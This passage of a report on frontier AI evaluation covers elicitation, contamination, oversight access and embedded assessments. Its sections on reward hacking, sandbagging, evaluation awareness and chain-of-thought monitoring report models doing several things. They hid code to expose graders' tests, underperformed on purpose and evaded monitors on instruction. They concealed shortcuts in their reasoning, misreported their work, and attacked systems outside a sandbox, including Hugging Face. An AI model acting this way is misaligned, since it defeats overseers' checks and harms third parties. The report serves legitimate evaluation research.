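Testers could decide when to stop by checking whether the score is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues consider a score to have levelled off when it rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this rate by subtracting the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the full budget, then dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.301. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 42% at 50 million, the rate is about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so under this rule the tester would continue.

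Testing a model until its score stops rising could be expensive. All ten models that AISI ran on its shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A pledge would therefore need a spending limit, and a promise to label the result a lower bound if the score is still rising at that limit. Even a score that has levelled off may not show what the model can do, because scores can also level off when the harness is poor or the model is stuck on an early step.

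AISI describes another possible rule, based on a measure that Irregular proposed. Testers calculate the cost per success at several budgets and choose the budget where it is lowest. Above that budget, much of the extra money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. This rule suits an attacker who wants value for money, but a government with a specific target might keep paying. Testers also cannot use it when a model never succeeds, which is when a developer most wants to say that the model is safe.

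The safety margin has to cover both chance and any abilities the testers failed to elicit. To allow for chance, a developer can compare the threshold with the upper bound on the model's success rate instead of the observed score, so 60 failures with no successes would count as 5%, not zero. To allow for missed abilities, it could use past experience. If better harnesses have typically added 15 percentage points to a test score and the threshold is 30%, it could introduce the safeguards when the model scores 15%.

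Past gains may be a poor guide to future ones, however. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose 66 points with the Naptime harness, and few margins would have covered that. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. By comparison, Anthropic once treated a fourfold increase in effective compute as enough to require a full new assessment. A pledge should therefore also commit the developer to retest a released model when a much better harness or fine-tuning method appears, even if the model has not changed.

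## What can make an evaluation score misleading

A score can be inaccurate even after thorough elicitation, because the model may have seen the answers in training, earned points through a loophole, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. Some of these problems raise a score and others lower it. In a capability evaluation, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because a developer may release a model it should have held back. The reverse is true in a safety evaluation.

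### Contamination, broken tasks and refusals

Contamination happens when a test's questions, answers or close variants appear in the training data, or when the model can find them during the test, for example by browsing the web. It raises the score because the model can recall or look up an answer it could not have worked out. OpenAI advises outside testers to use private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

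Private tests are harder for others to check. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking, partly to prevent contamination.

A developer can also contaminate a test of behaviour by training the model on similar situations. OpenAI addressed this for GPT-6 Astra by writing some of its alignment evaluations after training ended. In one of them, a second AI system blocks a command as unsafe, and the model passes if it does not try to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, and Astra did in none.

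Broken tasks usually lower a score. A file may be missing, the answer key may be wrong, or the scorer may require a detail that isn't in the instructions. But a broken task can raise the score if it exposes the answer, as when a software project's history contains the correct fix. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends inspecting test items by hand and comparing automated grading with human judgements on a representative sample.

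A grader can be biased even when it works as intended. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, can favour long answers because they have more chances to meet the scoring criteria. On the professional version of the test, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by about 3.5 points (1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500), from 68.2 to 64.7.

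Refusals lower a capability score, and OpenAI corrects for them by counting them as successes. On 322 virology questions, this raised Astra's score from 56% to 63%, both far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%. On 108 questions about common laboratory protocols, the score rose from 41% to 45% and stayed below the threshold of 54%. The correction moved Astra across the threshold only on the 60-question laboratory test. Astra also refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and its reported scores changed sharply as a result. OpenAI attributes this mostly to safety training. Readers need to know how many answers were refusals before they compare two models.

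### Reward hacking and METR's time horizon

Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work, raises a capability score if testers do not notice it. Models often learn to do this in training, according to the AI security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. A model that earns rewards for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task.

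Reward hacking has had a large effect on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

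METR's first calculation for GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. When METR stopped counting those as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

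| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | The model gets credit for work it did not do, and the result is far beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

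METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluation meant to provide independent evidence therefore had to rely partly on evidence from the developer.

Some newer models cheat far less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports Gray Swan's results on 25 scenarios, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because these rates differ so much, ranking models by scores that nobody has checked for cheating could put them in the wrong order.

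### Would testers notice sandbagging?

A model can lower its capability score by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and its deliberate mistakes can look just like honest ones. Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. For GPT-5.5, it created a scenario in which a high score might lead the developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on another task.

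GPT-5.5 scored well when Apollo gave it an incentive to do badly, to test whether it would sandbag (deliberately underperform). But in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The incentive may have caused that suspicion. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered well because it realised that Apollo was looking for sandbagging. In the second case, its high scores would be a poor guide to what it would do if it believed its release was really at stake.

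OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by the model Astra. It told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another AI model checked Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's under the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

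In OpenAI's experiment, Astra evaded detection only when told to. When it was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning but was not asked to evade detection, the monitor caught about as many deliberate mistakes as before. Still, because Astra can evade detection on instruction, a developer can no longer treat clean-looking reasoning as good evidence that a model tried its best. Where testers have correct answers, fine-tuning the model on them is a better check. This restored full performance in every locked model that Taylor and colleagues studied.

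### How evaluation awareness changes behaviour

Newer models recognise tests more often. On Apollo's tests of strategic deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of these tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment because awareness was so high.

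The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google's latest model is much more aware of being tested, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at noticing tests. The models pick up on made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A test realistic enough to go unnoticed by one model may therefore be detected by its successor.

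Testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched, and there is some evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice called the findings very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark may understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

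*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behavior in OpenAI's Respecting Warnings test with their behavior in similar situations from real use of Codex. In the test, a model runs into a barrier while working, such as an access-denied error, and should not look for a way around it. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

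The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen then told models only that this was an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the right purpose raised performance substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

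The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. But the finding complicates comparisons between models. Astra failed the Respecting Warnings test in 19% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training, so Astra can't have been trained on it directly. Some of the improvement could still come from Astra guessing better what the test is for, which would not make it safer in real use.

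A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access. It often reasoned that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the result is weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. However, models from other developers have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated. According to a passage quoted by the blog onexerxes, Google also found that Gemini sometimes takes more undesired actions when it reasons that a test is contrived.

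Testers can partly correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested by using realistic material and setting aside the runs in which the model voiced suspicion. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' real use of Codex and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is better evidence that Astra improved than its result on the Respecting Warnings test, although OpenAI could exclude only the tasks on which a model had written down its suspicion.

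### Why testers want to read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering or acting. Testers want to read it because it may reveal whether a wrong answer was a mistake or deliberate.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it accurately reflects the model's thinking. Forkast reports that Apollo found fewer mentions of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, but warned that this was "not an unambiguous improvement". The model might have been less aware of being tested, or its awareness might have become less visible.

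Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

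During the run, solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26% more common, even though the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

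Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. METR also credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was overt. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

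Astra has fewer visible problems, but its reasoning is also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the reasoning is often shorter and contains less of the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI asked for reasoning in a particular style, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In a March 2026 study, 13 earlier models managed this between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

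OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but does not yet know why this control increased. A promise not to train against the reasoning is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Developers could also promise to measure how readable the reasoning is in each new model and publish the result, as OpenAI did for Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

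OpenAI has said it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders could not tell whether a future model had crossed it.

A monitor can miss more of a model's violations when it also reads the model's reasoning. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's system card does not explain the difference. A plausible justification may have led the monitor to classify a bad action as harmless, so testers should also judge the actions on their own.

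### What developers promise about these hazards

To avoid contamination, developers need to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI specifies which of Astra's alignment evaluations it wrote after training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. These statements describe what OpenAI did for one model and don't commit it to doing the same for the next.

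Signatories to the EU Code of Practice come closest to promising not to train on test material, because the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity. Anthropic (2025) covered contamination of evaluation data in its pilot sabotage report. A blanket promise would be hard to keep because public test questions get copied onto web pages that developers collect for training. A developer could more realistically promise to filter out known test material, search for leaks, and disclose any it finds.

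Google and OpenAI both say they avoid training against written reasoning. The Google accident shows that penalties used in training can reach the reasoning by mistake, so such a promise should include checking for this and reporting it if it happens.

OpenAI advises evaluators to review sample transcripts for cheating and other hazards every time they run an assessment. It has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. The EU Code requires a developer's report to include five random samples per evaluation, which is too few to find rare cheating reliably. If a model cheats in 4% of runs, five random samples have about an 18% chance of including a case (1 − 0.96^5).

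Reviewers also have to compare what the model did with what it said it did. An automated grader flagged solutions by Fable 5.2 that looked honest when peralice skimmed the transcripts. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code, and that the difference was material.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. It does not promise to do this in its own system cards, although it did publish Astra's biology scores with and without the correction for refusals. Developers could promise to publish scores under each way of counting cheating, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

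## How much time and access outside evaluators get

Reviewing transcripts, improving a harness and rerunning broken tasks all take time. In the cases developers and evaluators have documented, outside evaluators usually had about a week with a frontier model before its release. They could see only what the developer chose to show them. Since March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some evaluators work inside their offices, which can give those evaluators more time and access, though the companies still decide most of the terms.

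### Testing windows since 2024

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected access periods from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so single entries may still contain errors. The table gives the main entries for specialist evaluators. The compilation ends with GPT-5.5, and the last row adds the three days that Apollo Research had for its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The right-hand column converts each window into business days, because the EU Code of Practice treats 20 of them as suitable for most evaluations.

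| Model and release | Evaluator | Window | Business days (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI; Apollo | Less than a week | 5 at most |
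| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | 3 at most |

None of these windows reached 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and sharing preliminary results on 1 August. The three windows from 2026 are all much shorter than GPT-5's.

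The list may not be typical of the industry, because outsiders tested many other models before release for periods that were never disclosed. Some earlier testing periods look longer. OpenAI gave red teamers snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch, and Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the GPT-4o figure covers the whole programme, and an individual red teamer may have worked for only a few days of it.

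The length of an access window can also overstate the time spent testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch but indicated that it had less time than that for testing.

### What a short window prevents

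A few days can be enough to run an existing test. SecureBio had its own biology evaluations ready when it received GPT-5.5, so it could do more in eight days than a team that had to build its evaluations first.

Evaluators need more time when they have to develop new tests. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was probably better than rushing a test, which might have produced a reassuring but unreliable result. But it left the public without Apollo's judgement on a model that Anthropic released anyway.

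Evaluators with little time may also have to report their first impression, which can be wrong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time.

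The developer also needs time to fix any problems the evaluators find. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI launched it on 12 September. If METR had found something serious, OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model or built a new safeguard in three days, so it would have had to postpone the launch or release the model with the problem.

A month of outside testing can be feasible even when a developer releases a new model every couple of months, because outsiders can test an early checkpoint while the developer finishes the model. OpenAI warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September, a span of 20 business days counting both dates. Evaluators would still need a few days at the end to repeat their most important tests on the final version.

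The number of days is only a rough measure of effort. Six people working for three days put in slightly more time than one person working for three weeks, but they cannot run an experiment that takes two weeks. A developer could meet a 20-day norm and still get a superficial evaluation if the evaluator can spare only one person, or if the developer caps how many queries that person can send.

### What the testers could see

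Outside evaluators' access to models has improved more clearly than the time they get. In 2024, Google gave its outside testers only black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI now lets METR and Apollo read its models' reasoning, and it gave SecureBio access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with some or all of the biological safeguards removed.

Outside evaluators often test a version that differs from the released model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, which let it check whether results changed between them.

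Evaluators have also begun to get access to models that a company has not decided to release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use and monitoring, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They could not veto the report, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

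An evaluator with only remote access to a model can find out whether it tries to evade a simulated monitor, but not whether the company's real monitor covers the agents that write its code. To check that, the evaluator needs to see the company's own systems.

### What evaluators gain by working inside

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock and seven co-authors, September 2026) describes what this adds to remote testing.

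Its main benefit is that evaluators can test the safeguards a company actually uses. A developer could build a copy for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to confirm that it was accurate, and it would soon be out of date because companies constantly change their internal systems. METR described one weakness it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

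Embedded evaluators can also follow up on what they find. For example, they can ask an engineer why a log has a gap, then check the answer against the system. This makes it harder for a company to leave something out, by accident or on purpose.

Outside evaluators can also examine a model during training. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A tester with only the final checkpoint would have missed the rise. Worrying behaviour can also become invisible by the end of training if the model learns to describe it in innocent terms or stops writing it down. An easy first step would be for evaluators to supply tests that the developer runs on its own checkpoints, without delaying the release.

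On-site work can be safer for the developer, because nobody has to send login details for a sensitive model over the internet. The concern is realistic, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was only for public models and METR believed they had obtained no sensitive information. However, evaluators working in a developer's office can overhear confidential information. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

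One remedy is a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The United States bars some senior bank examiners for a year from paid work for a bank they have supervised. A similar rule might deter good candidates in a field with so few specialists, but it would reduce an evaluator's temptation to please a future employer.

### The first three engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. METR's public account does not mention testing whether staff review the monitors' alarms and act on them in time.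 It also does not describe a formal way to escalate a concern if Anthropic had refused to fix something.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site and its devices stayed in the building. They too found several new weaknesses. OpenAI reported that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

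OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the summary omits anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

During the same weeks, the two organisations also investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators concluded that hundreds of agents had cooperated in the attack, mainly to learn how the test they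 were taking would be scored.

OpenAI set the dates to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. Outsiders may most need answers to these excluded questions, because they bear on whether something similar could happen again. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

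Within these limits, the outside evaluators had good access. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also had to request data from OpenAI instead of retrieving it themselves.

Extra time made a large difference. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and for the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI invited them back and supplied about a thousand more. On the third visit they also discovered that a recurring term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent. With only the two days originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on less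 than a quarter of the records.

Even so, three people could not read all the records, since many were millions of tokens long. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the three delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. It was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

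OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. The admission suggests that refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent if the developer decides whether to invite it back.

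### What chief executives promised in September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company could redact material that was legally privileged, commercially sensitive, security-sensitive or confidential to third parties, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

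Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* dates this pledge to 12 September. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support, which is much weaker than a commitment to host evaluators.

"Employee-like" access is a demanding standard, because employees can message colleagues, follow up on rumours and look at systems that no contract mentions. But employees' access varies a great deal, so a company could give evaluators a junior engineer's permissions and still call their access employee-like. Amodei's comparison with the risk assessment teams is more useful because it specifies which employees' access evaluators should match.

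### Seven questions an agreement has to settle

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven design questions and recommends an answer to each as a starting point.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; model alignment; other areas | At least the first three |
| How do they gather information? | Testing systems; questioning staff; reading documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work; the developer gives reasons for any refusal |
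| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer wishes; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, on top of the continuous work |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four before the work starts |
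| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control, and a published response from the developer |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The senior employee first, then the board or a similar body; in time, a government body as a last resort |

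The case for continuous assessment is that findings go out of date quickly. A company may change its monitors, give its agents new tools or start using a stronger model the week after the evaluators leave. If the developer also decides when to invite them back, it may choose a time when it expects a good result. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, the paper would accept regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after major events, but only as an interim step.

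This would need many more evaluators. Six people at each of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment would be 36 of the few hundred specialists Brundage and colleagues counted in January 2026. That is possible, but it would leave fewer people to test models before release. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to share their hosts' views. The paper suggests rotating them, or having colleagues from outside the building review their findings.

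Developers may like the recommendation on reporting least, because a detailed report lets outsiders judge the evidence but also creates more opportunities to reveal a weakness or a trade secret. The paper discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but the public would then see mostly favourable reports. The paper instead recommends a narrow right to redact, with the evaluator stating whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

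### What Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged since

The first evaluator Anthropic named was a commercial firm, Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture will act as an embedded evaluator through its specialist AI business, Faculty, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, which is hard to reconcile with the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter that evaluators have no other significant business with a developer. Faculty's staff may do excellent work, but outsiders will have reason to wonder whether Accenture would risk the wider partnership over a critical report.

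Anthropic's October arrangement with METR is much closer to what Amodei promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says six researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of the risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment. It gave up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the redactions.

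Anthropic has a three-tier system for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one so far in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. It matters which tier a favourable review comes from, because Anthropic could have held back an unfavourable one from the lowest tier.

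Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six may not be too few in itself, because the US nuclear regulator can station as few as two resident inspectors at a plant. But those inspectors work from detailed rules at plants that change slowly, whereas METR's team has to invent many of its methods while the systems it studies are changing. Krell is probably right that the findings will cover only part of what Anthropic does.

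OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to some of the resources its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

- **Apollo** has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
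- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on agreeing its scope.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The two also intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

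Apollo will have far more time than the three days it had with Astra. If all six members of its team work full time, they will put in about 500 working days. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but if an employee warns Apollo about a problem that left no written trace, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

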